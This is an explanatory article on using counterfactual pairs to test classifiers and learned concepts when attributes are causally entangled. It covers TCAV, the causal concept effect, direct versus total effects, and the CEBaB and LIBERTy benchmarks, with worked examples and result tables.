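# Testing learned concepts by intervention when attributes are causally entangled

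## What does a test with counterfactual pairs measure?

A counterfactual pair is two inputs to a machine-learning model that should differ only in one attribute and in whatever changing that attribute would affect. An attribute is a property of what the input shows or describes, such as a photographed person's age, whether they are smiling, or whether a restaurant review is favourable. Researchers run the model on both inputs and compare the results. If a classifier that sorts photographs into men and women gives different answers for two photographs that differ only in a pair of glasses, then glasses affect its classification.

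Researchers use such tests because the numbers inside a neural network carry no labels, and a network can produce the right answer for a bad reason. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes skin-cancer detectors that can rely on skin markings or plasters instead of the lesion, and brain-disease models that can rely on a participant's sex or recruitment site. High accuracy would not reveal either problem, but removing the plaster from the picture and running the model again might reveal the first.

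The two inputs in a counterfactual pair are meant to differ in one attribute and "in nothing else", which is hard to define when attributes depend on one another. One attribute may cause another, as when smiling lifts the cheeks and tends to open the mouth. Two attributes may share a cause, as when beards and neckties appear together in photographs because mostly men wear both. Or one may partly constitute another, as when praise for the food is part of what makes a review favourable. All such dependence is called causal entanglement. Because of it, we have to decide what "changing only the smile" means before we can measure its effect.

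### Finding a concept inside a model

A learned concept is a model's internal representation of an attribute in the world. It may be a single unit, a direction among the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input), or the output of a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read the attribute from those activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear version of a probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are fitted numbers, and g turns the weighted sum into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the attribute can be decoded from the layer, but not that the model uses the attribute.

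TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is meant to get from the first claim to the second. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with the question of whether stripes matter when an image network recognises zebras. The analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points from "not striped" towards "striped". For each zebra picture, the analyst computes whether the zebra output would increase if the activations moved a tiny step along that vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Since any random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, against different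 random sets, and accept the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

This improves on a bare probe, because the derivative concerns the network's output. But the direction still comes from example pictures, so it also reflects whatever else the striped pictures have in common. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fitted such vectors on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes. The vectors for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" pointed in similar directions, and pushing an image generator along the "necktie" vector could add a moustache too. Kim and colleagues had already seen this with brown and black hair, and regarded it as natural and even useful for comparing related concepts, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to test one attribute.

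Rane and colleagues show how much correlations in the audit images can distort concept scores. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained a microscope lens, an imaging artifact, and then audited it on sets of images in which they had inserted the lens into a growing share of the melanoma pictures. The classifier cannot have learned to rely on the lens, but the linear probe's score for it rose as the lens became more correlated with melanoma in the audit images, reaching up to 12% of the total importance assigned to all the concepts. The scores from two kinds of concept activation vector also stayed high. The researchers' own method, which divides each layer's variance among all the concepts at once, gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers.

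### Seeing and doing

The standard tool for separating what one observes from what one brings about is the structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the model as having four parts: background variables U, which stand for everything outside the model; the variables V inside it; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x, so X no longer responds to its usual causes. The other equations stay the same, so variables that depend on X still respond to it.

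Two dice illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Let X be the sum of the dice. If an observer sees that X is 2, both dice must show one, so their difference is zero. If the observer instead reports X as 2 regardless of the roll, which is do(X = 2), the probability that the difference is zero remains one in six.

The more useful example from Bareinboim and colleagues concerns a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps these patients and kills the rest. Hypertension occurs only in resistant patients, and doctors usually prescribe the drug when they see hypertension. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one were, 40% would. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause that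 affects both who gets the drug and who survives. Intervening removes the confounding because treatment no longer depends on the symptom. Similarly, if sex affects both who wears a necktie and what a classifier outputs, neckties can look important to the classifier even when its output does not depend on them.

Unlike the averages discussed so far, a counterfactual concerns a particular case, such as whether the drug would have saved a patient who went without it and died. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for answering such questions.

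1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the noise terms.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with the chosen value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else from the altered equations and the inferred noise.

In the drug example, the abduction step gives a probability of about 2.2% that an untreated patient who died was resistant. The action step sets the treatment to "yes". Treated patients survive exactly when they are resistant, so the prediction step also gives about a 2.2% chance that the drug would have saved this patient. Bareinboim and colleagues obtain the same figure.

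For a photograph, the noise covers everything about that particular picture that the listed attributes don't determine, such as the pose, the lighting and the shape of the nose. Inferring this noise, setting the smile to a chosen value and recomputing the picture produces the second member of a counterfactual pair. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that people who work on explainable AI also use "counterfactual explanation" for a similar input that gets a different prediction. Finding such an input doesn't require a causal model.

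### Two uses of a pair

A counterfactual pair can show whether a model's output depends on an attribute. The researcher alters the glasses, keeps the face the same, and checks whether the probability of "woman" changes. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Counterfactual pairs can also test whether a learned concept responds to its own attribute and no other. The researcher measures an internal quantity, such as the output of a smile probe, on at least two kinds of pair. The probe's output should change when the smile changes and stay the same when only the lighting changes.

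Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) formalised this second use in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. In their example, a robot has to grasp objects, and its features for shape and position should not change when only an object's colour does. They set the factors that a feature ought to track and take the feature's average value. Then they also set another factor to a new value and measure how far the average moves, a distance they call the post-interventional disagreement. Their framework allows factors to correlate, for instance because a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, but it does not allow one factor to cause another. This restriction matters because, if smiling raises the cheeks, a good cheekbone detector ought to respond to a smile.

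*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods of finding concepts in language models, applies the same two requirements to changes made inside the model. In the version that *SAEBench* (2025) uses, researchers replace part of the model's internal representation of Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo. One score measures whether the model now completes sentences as though Paris were in Japan, and another measures whether it still gives French as the language of Paris.

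The two uses can give different answers about the same model, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. A network may contain a direction that responds only to smiling but has no influence on its output. Or its output may depend on smiling through a direction that also responds to cheekbones.

Ordinary photographs don't help much with either use, because one can rarely find two images that differ only in the attribute being tested. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out. The paper therefore uses approximate pairs. It matches images with one value of the attribute to images with the other so that the total distance between their embeddings, the network's own coordinates for them, is as small as possible. This works to the extent that images with nearby embeddings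 have similar style and stroke width, and where they don't, someone has to make the missing image.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned the first use into a number. (They write "concept" for the property of the picture, that is, for an attribute.) Suppose that cars and bicycles appear together in street photographs with a correlation of 0.8, but that editing the cars out leaves a classifier's output for "bicycle" virtually unchanged. An explanation of that classifier should not mention cars. Their definition is

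CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output, C records whether the attribute is present, and E is an average over the images that the generating process produces. Medical statisticians would recognise the average treatment effect, with an attribute as the treatment and a prediction as the outcome. The definition also mentions the generating process for a reason. Pasting a car into a finished photograph and letting a real street acquire a car are different processes, and the effect may differ between them.

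Take away the do and what remains is a correlational score:

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

This compares images that happen to have the attribute with images that happen not to, along with everything else that distinguishes the two groups.

The experiments used small classifiers and a kind of image generator that the field has since moved on from, but their logic still holds. In the simplest dataset, each image shows a single bar. The bar's orientation is the class the network must predict, and its colour, red or green, is the attribute. Because the researchers draw the bars themselves, they can change a bar's colour while keeping its position and width fixed, and so measure the true effect of colour.

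Nobody can do that for photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder generates an image from a code and labels for the class and the attribute. They used it to make two estimates. Dec-CaCE generates two images from the same random code, one with the attribute and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs for them. EncDec-CaCE infers the code of a real image, regenerates the image with the attribute flipped, and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the generated image. This second estimate follows Pearl's three steps fairly closely and has the advantage of applying to individual images. For one face with glasses, removing the glasses lowered the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40, an effect of 0.48.

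The table gives some of the results. A 60/40 split, for example, means that 60% of one class and 40% of the other have the attribute.

| Data | True effect | Two generated images | Original and generated | Correlational score | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured bars, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Coloured bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coloured bars, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
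| Coloured digits, strongest bias | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.16 |
| Coloured digits, weakest bias | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Object pasted into a room, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Object pasted into a room, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair in CelebA, 60/40 | 0.049 (StarGAN) | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blonde hair in CelebA, 99/1 | 0.523 (StarGAN) | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1 |

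In the first row, where the split was 60/40, repainting the bars did not change the classifier's output, but the correlational score was still 0.21. The split itself accounts for nearly all of that score. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that always gets the orientation right, and whose output doesn't depend on colour, will still output "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars.

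TCAV's 0.76 is a fraction of inputs and the 0.00 is a change in probability, so they are not on the same scale. The neutral value in Kim and colleagues' significance test is also 0.5. Comparing 0.76 with 0.00 therefore exaggerates TCAV's error, but it is still an error. Goyal and colleagues also describe a 90/10 split in which TCAV scored 1.0 even though the network's predictions still did not depend on colour.

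At 99/1 the classifier used colour, with a true effect of 0.58. Comparing two generated images gave an estimate of 0.59. Comparing originals with their generated counterparts gave 0.30, and at 99/50 it gave almost zero, when the true effect was 0.39. This second comparison mixes the change of attribute with whatever else the generator alters when it redraws a picture.

Results on the other datasets were broadly similar. The coloured digits are handwritten numerals, with each class tinted in shades around its own colour, and both generator estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect. For the third dataset, the researchers pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse; with more distinct scenes, the classifier tended to ignore the object, leaving no effect to measure. The estimate from comparing two generated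 images was within about 0.06 of the true effect at every split.

CelebA, the dataset of real photographs, provides the weakest evidence. Nobody can change a photographed person's hair after the fact, so the reference figures come from applying the same comparison to the originals and counterparts generated by a second image generator, StarGAN. The close match between 0.523 and 0.513 shows that the two generators give similar results, but not that either is right.

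Most users will have no known true effect to check against, so Goyal and colleagues propose two control checks and run them on the digits. The positive control uses the class label as the attribute. Changing a 3 into a 7, for example, must change a competent classifier's output a great deal. They measured a score of 0.152, against an upper limit of about 0.2. The score averages absolute changes in probability over ten classes, so moving all the probability from one digit to another gives (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. The null control adds a dummy attribute to each image with probability one half, independently of the digit. This attribute should have no effect, and they measured 0.003.

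They rightly say that failing a check suggests the estimate is probably badly wrong, while passing does not make it correct. The dummy attribute correlates with nothing, so a generator has nothing to confuse it with. Neither control tests for the main danger, which is that the generator may confound attributes itself, such as by drawing a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle.

### From pictures to text

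*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) soon applied the same measure to language. It considers a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles, and asks whether the politician in the article or the adjectives determine its output. Naming a controversial politician changes which adjectives a writer picks and which other politicians the article mentions. At the time, it was nearly impossible to produce a version of the article that differed only in the politician, so *CausaLM* alters the model's representation of the text instead. It trains a copy of the language model to "forget" the chosen attribute while retaining others.

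Language models have since made rewriting easier. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) grade other explanation methods against the causal concept effect, both on average and for individual texts. They define a structural causal model for, say, job applications. Its equations link attributes such as race to others, and in the last step a language model turns the attribute values into a CV. To make a counterfactual, they set one attribute and let the change run through the equations before the language model writes the new CV. They keep all the noise fixed, including the sample text and persona given to the language model. In CV screening and two other tasks, they found that some models, including GPT-4o, respond very little to demographic attributes, possibly because of training meant to produce that result.

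Toker and colleagues let the change run through the equations, unlike the 2019 paper by Goyal and colleagues. In the 2019 model, one function draws all the attributes together from a noise term, and a second function turns them into an image. The intervention changes a single attribute after the draw and leaves the others as they were, even if they would change in reality. It therefore measures a direct effect, whereas Toker and colleagues measure a total effect, which includes what happens through changes in other attributes.

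Goyal and colleagues state the assumption behind this, which is that it must be possible to intervene on one concept "while leaving all others the same". They note that this might fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, "blond hair" and "black hair" could be two yes-or-no attributes of a face. If we sample a blond person and set black hair to "yes" while leaving blond hair at "yes", the second function has to produce hair that is entirely blond and entirely black. No photograph fits that description, so the definition has no images to average over.

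## Should the other attributes stay fixed or respond?

If we edit a smile into a photograph, we can leave the cheeks where they were or raise them as a real smile would. Both edits are reasonable, but they measure different things. Which one makes a valid counterfactual pair depends on the question and on why the attributes occur together.

### Why two attributes go together

Structural causal models supply a simple rule, which *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) writes in roughly this form:

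V(u) under do(A = a′) = V(u), for every variable V that is neither A nor a descendant of A

Here u stands for the noise terms, and a descendant of A is any variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. In words, only A's descendants respond to the change.

Suppose first that one attribute causes the other, as smiling causes high cheekbones. If a researcher adds a smile, the second picture should also show the cheekbones this person has when smiling. But a researcher who changes the cheekbones should leave the smile alone, because cheekbones don't cause smiles.

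Two attributes may instead share a cause. People who pose for a photograph are more likely to smile and to wear make-up, but smiling does not cause them to wear make-up. A valid pair therefore changes the smile and leaves the make-up as it was. Similarly, a bird's species determines both its breast colour and the shape of its beak, so changing the breast colour should leave the beak the same, even if no real bird has that combination. *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) has a model describe the pictured animal with one attribute changed, such as breast colour, and all the others unchanged, and then searches for a picture that fits the description.

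The association may also come from how someone selected the data. If a picture agency keeps only photographs of people who are smiling or wearing make-up, every unsmiling face in its archive wears make-up, even if the two attributes are unrelated in the world. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) groups selection with common causes, since both produce an association without either attribute affecting the other. The images in a valid pair again differ only in the smile, so the second may be an unsmiling face without make-up, which the agency would have rejected.

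It is easy to leave an arrow out of a causal graph. *GLANCE* (2022) explains a classifier of face photographs whose causal structure is unknown. It picks ten "seemingly orthogonal" attributes, including smiling, high cheekbones and an open mouth, and assumes a graph in which none of them affects another. Under that graph, a valid smile edit would leave the cheeks and mouth unchanged.

Some dispute that attributes upstream of the change should stay the same. Setting a smile from outside overrides the equation that produced it, and *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) notes that critics call this a "small miracle". A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background circumstances instead. On this reading, if the person had been smiling, the photograph would more likely have been posed, so the make-up may change too. This may be a sensible way to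 think about how people respond to changed circumstances, but it is awkward for testing a classifier, because if a pair of photographs differs in both smile and make-up, we can't tell which difference changed the output.

### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier gives each face the score

0.4 × smile + 0.3 × cheekbones + 0.2 × make-up

where each attribute is 1 if present and 0 if not. Smiling raises the chance of high cheekbones from 0.3 to 0.6. Make-up appears on 0.6 of smiling faces and 0.4 of unsmiling ones, but only because both are commoner in posed photographs.

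The direct effect of smiling is the change in score when the smile changes and the other attributes stay fixed. Only the first term changes, so the effect is 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.40.

The total effect also includes what smiling does to the cheekbones. Their average contribution rises by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.09, so the total effect is 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49. The make-up term doesn't change because smiling doesn't affect make-up.

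The plain difference compares the two groups of photographs as they are. Smiling faces score 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.70 on average, and unsmiling faces score 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.17. The difference, 0.53, exceeds the total effect by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04, which is the contribution of the make-up.

| Quantity | Value | Cheekbones | Make-up | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
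| Direct effect | 0.40 | Same | Same | How much does the score depend on the smile itself? |
| Total effect | 0.49 | Respond | Same | How much would scores rise, on average, if people smiled? |
| Plain difference | 0.53 | Differ | Differ | How much higher do the smiling faces in this collection score? |

All three numbers are correct. Someone who wants to know whether smiling people get better scores from the current system needs 0.53, but it would be a mistake to read that number as the effect of smiling.

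In this example the extra 0.04 is easy to remove, but only if someone has recorded which photographs were posed. Suppose half the photographs are posed, 75% of posed and 25% of unposed subjects smile, and 70% of posed and 30% of unposed subjects wear make-up. These figures produce the 0.6 and 0.4 above. Among posed photographs, smiling and unsmiling faces wear make-up equally often, so the difference between them is 0.49. The same holds among unposed photographs.

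The total effect is an average and may not match the effect on any single face. If smiling never lowers anyone's cheekbones, 30% of people have high cheekbones anyway, 30% have them only when smiling, and 40% never do. Adding a smile raises the score by 0.70 for the middle group and by 0.40 for everyone else, which averages 0.49. To make a valid pair from one photograph, the researcher has to work out which group the person belongs to. An unsmiling face with high cheekbones will keep them. An unsmiling face without them has a 3 in 7 chance of gaining them, and the attribute labels aren't enough to determine whether it will. That information, if it is available at all, is in the noise that Pearl's abduction step is meant to infer from the picture.

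### When the effects do not add up

The example is simple because the classifier adds up a separate score for each attribute, which neural networks rarely do. If the classifier also added 0.1 for a face with both a smile and high cheekbones, the direct effect of smiling would be 0.4 with the cheekbones held low and 0.5 with them held high. The direct effect would then be ambiguous unless we specified the cheekbone level.

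One standard choice is the natural direct effect. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020), a paper on systems that answer questions about pictures, describes it as disabling the ability of the mediator (the intermediate variable) to respond. Each face keeps the cheekbones it would have without the smile. Since 30% of faces then have high cheekbones, the direct effect is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.43. The total effect is 0.55, so the remaining 0.12 is the effect through the cheekbones. We could instead give each face the cheekbones it would have with the smile. The direct effect is then 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46, which leaves 0.09 for the cheekbones. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the 0.1 bonus depends on both attributes.

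Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, split the total effect inside a network into a direct part, a part through each learned concept, and a remainder for interactions among the concepts. The direct part is zero because their network lets the input reach the output only through the learned concepts. They also train the network to make the separate contributions add up to the total effect. This removes the ambiguity by changing the model, which someone auditing a finished model can't do.

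Direct effects are also hard to measure in practice, because holding the consequences fixed requires listing them. *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (2025) warns that mediators can be unknown, hard to measure or too numerous to account for. For example, a smile also narrows the eyes. If "narrow eyes" isn't on the researcher's list, the supposed direct effect of smiling includes the effect of narrowed eyes on the score.

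### What a correct detector should do

The same distinction matters when a researcher tests a learned concept instead of the model's final output. A perfect cheekbone detector would be a probe that outputs 1 exactly when the cheekbones are high. If the researcher adds smiles to unsmiling faces, lets the other attributes respond, and the cheekbones rise in 30% of the faces, then the detector's output should change in 30% of the pairs.

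A test that counts every response to smiling as leakage (information about one attribute in the learned concept for another) would fail this detector and rank a probe that always outputs 0 above it. The test should instead penalize the gap between a detector's response and the response a correct detector would give. The table compares the perfect detector with a smile detector mislabelled as a cheekbone detector.

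| Change made to the faces | Faces whose cheekbones change | Perfect detector responds in | Mislabelled smile detector responds in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile added, consequences follow | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Smile added, cheekbones stay fixed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Make-up added | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheekbones changed, smile stays fixed | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The evaluator has to compare results face by face, because a faulty detector could respond in the right percentage of faces, 30%, but pick the wrong ones. The evaluator also has to decide on the right answers before running the test. In *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, Kim and Kim (2026) likewise ask evaluators of reasoning to specify what should change under an intervention and what should remain stable.

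Several researchers have built a similar correction into scores that need no counterfactual pairs. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) calls a learned concept pure if it predicts the other attributes about as well as its own true label does. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the leakage between two learned concepts ĉᵢ and ĉⱼ, whose true attributes are cᵢ and cⱼ, as

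max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)))

I is mutual information, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is entropy, the uncertainty in a single variable. In the smile example, if half of the faces smile, smiling and high cheekbones share about 0.067 bits of information. The outputs of two perfect detectors share the same amount, so their leakage is zero.

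A model can capture real dependence between concepts and still avoid leakage. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) compared its own measure of how robustly a model captures relations between concepts with a leakage score that uses true labels as the reference. On most of its datasets, methods that scored better on the robustness measure also leaked less.

These scores are a clear improvement on expecting zero dependence, but they can't replace an intervention. They compare amounts of association, and a detector can have the right amount because its errors offset each other. If a cheekbone detector misses some of what smiling does to the cheeks but also picks up make-up, the two errors can partly cancel in its association with smiling. Changing the make-up alone would show that the detector responds to it.

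### Smiles without cheeks

Changing an attribute while holding its consequences fixed can produce inputs that do not occur. Such inputs may fall outside the dataset's support, which is the set of attribute combinations that appear in it. The training data contains no examples of combinations outside the support, so it did not determine how the model should respond to them.

Suppose, unlike in the example above, that every smiling face in the training data had high cheekbones. One classifier scores faces as 0.4 × smile + 0.3 × cheekbones. A second uses the same formula but subtracts 0.4 from the score of any smiling face without high cheekbones. The two give identical scores to every photograph in the data and to every similar photograph they will be used on. With cheekbones held low, however, the direct effect of smiling is 0.40 for the first classifier and zero for the second. This difference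 comes entirely from how they score smiling faces without high cheekbones, which do not appear in the data or in use.

In the original example, 40% of smiling faces lack the "high cheekbones" label, so that combination of labels is common. But most of these people's cheeks still rise when they smile, just not enough to earn the label. If an editor adds a grin and keeps every pixel of the cheeks in place, the face has the mouth of one expression and the cheeks of another, so the image falls outside the support of the data even though its combination of labels does not.

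Rountree and colleagues keep the other concepts fixed when they intervene inside a network. They switch on the representation of an absent concept and train the network not to let it affect the output. In their driving task, exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" applies at any moment, so the altered representation contains two at once. Training on these impossible combinations at least gives the network a settled response to them, but an ordinary classifier has had no such training.

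Rare combinations are also harder to produce. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested image generators on 113 pairs of things that seldom appear together and on a common counterpart for each pair. The generators did well on the common pairs and consistently worse on the rare ones. A researcher who prompts for a smile without raised cheeks may therefore get a poor picture of one or a picture of something else.

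The direct effect is still sometimes what we want. Goyal and colleagues give the example of testing whether a classifier's output for "doctor" depends on sex, and say the ideal edit would replace male doctors with female doctors dressed and positioned in the same way. Such photographs exist, so the result is informative about ordinary use. When the attributes are more tightly linked, a total effect is usually easier to interpret, because letting the other attributes respond tends to keep the pair within the range of real inputs.

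### Editing restaurant reviews by hand

Two text benchmarks each take one of these approaches. For the older one, *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked paid online workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing one aspect of the meal and holding everything else constant. The four aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unmentioned. In one simplified illustration, a reviewer praises the lobster and the decor, complains about a rude waiter and gives four stars. When the lobster becomes terrible and the rest of the review stays the same, the rating drops to two.

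The editing brought the total to 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled every text for each aspect and for its overall rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editing goal. Meeting that goal often took a good deal of rewriting, so some of the changed wording probably had nothing to do with the aspect.

CEBaB instructs its workers to hold the other aspects fixed, and in its own causal graph that is right. The restaurant visit is a common cause of all four aspects, and none of them affects another. Direct and total effects on the classifier's output are then the same. Real restaurants may not be so obliging, since a noisy room can spoil the ambiance. If it does, the edits give a direct effect. (The overall rating raises a different difficulty, since the aspects partly make it up.)

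Turning a complaint about the food into praise raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average. The same change raised it by 0.98 stars for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the ratings. The same edits moved its predictions by 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of figures as well aligned. The four attributes do rank in the same order, but the model's response to service is about 45% larger than people's.

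The benchmark's main purpose was to grade explanation methods. Given a review and an edit, a method estimates how the model's output would change, and the researchers compare this estimate with the observed change. Most methods, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food on a review, the baseline finds another real review that has bad food but the same other aspect labels, and compares the model's outputs for the two. The baseline had the best results overall, although a method that removes an attribute from the model's representation tied with it on one of the three distance measures.

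### Writing texts from a causal model

Toker and colleagues wanted longer texts, more attributes and pairs whose differences come from a causal model instead of an editor's judgement. Each of the three datasets in LIBERTy has its own graph and equations:

- **Workplace violence.** A nurse talks to a personnel officer, and the model under test predicts whether the nurse will experience violence. Attributes include race, gender, age, department and seniority.
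- **Disease detection.** A patient describes symptoms in a forum post, and the model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza.
- **CV screening.** An applicant writes a personal statement, and the model rates the applicant's quality.

The equations for CV screening show how a change spreads. Education is a level from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its equation is

education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise

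rounded to a whole level and kept within the range. The codes are 0 for female and 1 for male, and race and age group are also small whole numbers. Take a woman whose race and age group both have code 1 and whose noise term is 0.35. Her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 = 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Change her gender to male and the sum becomes 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's. The higher degree then enters the equations for work experience, certificates and the rest. With a noise term of 0.1 for certificates, this applicant gains a professional certificate as well. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, then writes the new statement from the updated list.

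In the disease dataset, by contrast, the disease is a common cause of the symptoms, so removing a symptom doesn't change the disease. A patient whose post no longer mentions weakness still has influenza, although a good diagnostic model should now assign influenza a lower probability. Toker and colleagues therefore give no true effect for this dataset to compare the models with. Some symptoms do affect others. For example, a change in light sensitivity can bring on a headache.

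The resulting texts are imperfect. Human readers found 94.2% of the attribute values in them, but only 84.7% in the CVs. The published example of a CV pair changes only the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the second version also adds a mention of opportunities to lead teams.

### What the LIBERTy scores show

Toker and colleagues grade explanation methods on two measures. The error distance is the average of three distances between the estimated and actual change in the model's output, one for direction, one for size and one for both, so a perfect score is zero. Order-faithfulness is how often the method correctly predicts which of two attribute changes raises each output probability more. A perfect score is one, and guessing would give about a half. They also calculate a global version, which measures how well each method ranks the attributes by average importance.

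| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Global order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a similar text, using an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Match on predicted attribute probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Match on predicted attribute values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Match on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Match on an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
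| Ask a language model to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Erase the attribute from the representation (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Shapley values with TCAV vectors | – | – | 0.41 |

The scores are averages over up to five models. The best method is another form of matching. Some of its lead comes from one tested model, a DeBERTa, because the method's encoder is also a DeBERTa and was trained to predict the same label. The method's error is 0.16 on that model and 0.48 on GPT-4o.

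Rewriting did poorly on LIBERTy, although earlier researchers had found that language-model rewrites beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models and human editors both make the smallest edit that changes the attribute, so the models did well when human edits were the standard. I think part of the difference is that a minimal edit approximates a direct effect, while LIBERTy's reference is a total effect.

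One prompt used the graph to tell the rewriting model which attributes must stay fixed and which might respond. The paper's text calls this prompt the best of four, but it ranks third by score, with an error of 0.57. A prompt that the paper describes as fixing all the other attributes had an error of 0.54, though its actual wording says that some of them may need adjusting. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether fixing or adjusting works better.

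Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive each model is to each attribute by adding up the absolute changes in its output probabilities. From these scores, they found that GPT-4o responds little to demographic attributes, which they explain by its training against bias. The true effect in the table is the corresponding change in the outcome that the equations produce.

| Dataset | Attribute changed | GPT-4o | True effect |
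|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Gender | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| CV screening | Race | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| CV screening | Age | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| CV screening | Education | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| CV screening | Certificates | 0.227 | 0.599 |
| Workplace violence | Gender | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Workplace violence | Age | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Workplace violence | Race | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Workplace violence | Department | 1.203 | 1.232 |

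The low figures don't establish this explanation. In the CV graph, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and what education leads to, so a model could respond to gender in this test without using the stated gender. GPT-4o's response is 56% of the true effect for gender and 50% for education, so its response to gender isn't unusually low. Llama-3.1, which like GPT-4o was not trained on the data, has a sensitivity of between 0.21 and 0.23 for every attribute in the violence data, including department. That looks more like a generally weak response than special treatment of demographics.

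The exception is race in the violence data, where GPT-4o's response is well above the true effect. One possible reason is that race affects the risk of violence by two routes, which largely cancel in the equations. Each step up the race code lowers the risk by 0.2 directly, but it also raises the department code by 0.4, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the risk. A model that responded to the department and not to race would miss the direct reduction, so its response would be too large. Race could then have a large total effect on the model's output with no direct effect. Testing whether GPT-4o uses race itself would require changing race while holding the department fixed, which LIBERTy's equations would allow.

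### The graphs are stipulated

LIBERTy is open to the objection that it chose its own causal arrows and the numbers on them. It adapted the violence graph from a study of nurses in Minnesota and drew on labour and medical statistics for the other two, but much remains arbitrary. For example, it codes race from 0 for Black through Hispanic and White to 3 for Asian, and unrealistically adds 0.4 of an education level at each step.

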